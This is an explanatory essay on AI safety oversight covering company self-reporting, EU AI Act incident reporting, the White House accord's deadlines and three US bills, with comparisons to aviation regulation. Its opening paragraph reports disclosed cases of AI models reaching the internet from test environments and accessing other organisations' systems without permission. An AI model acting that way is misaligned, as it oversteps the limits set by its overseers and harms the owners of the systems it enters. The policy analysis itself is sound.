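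AI companies mostly investigate themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. The companies deserve credit for publishing these cases, but outsiders can't tell whether a company with no reported incidents has safer models or is less willing to look for problems and publish them.

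The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. There is some doubt about whether this includes cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission has said it does, but its guidance isn't binding. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Commission's reading is right, because the rule exists to give governments information that only the companies have. Even on that reading, companies would be reporting serious incidents to a regulator, whereas NASA's system collects reports of near misses from individual pilots and controllers who might otherwise stay quiet.

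### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord covers AI in general, despite its name. Mascellino describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

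The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
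| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

All of this is voluntary. The 1970s rules on ground proximity warning set one deadline for installing the device and a later one for having it work. The accord sets a deadline for putting audits in place but, as Stan notes, none for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also hire their own auditors, so the auditors are less independent than the NTSB.

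Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Self-policing has some value, since some airlines installed terrain maps before any rule required them. But the smaller and more reluctant airlines mostly waited for the mandate. The accord also doesn't bind any company that didn't sign it.

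Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a power close to the veto Davies had over British airliners. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. Liability would give companies a financial reason to protect people who never use their products, although most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.
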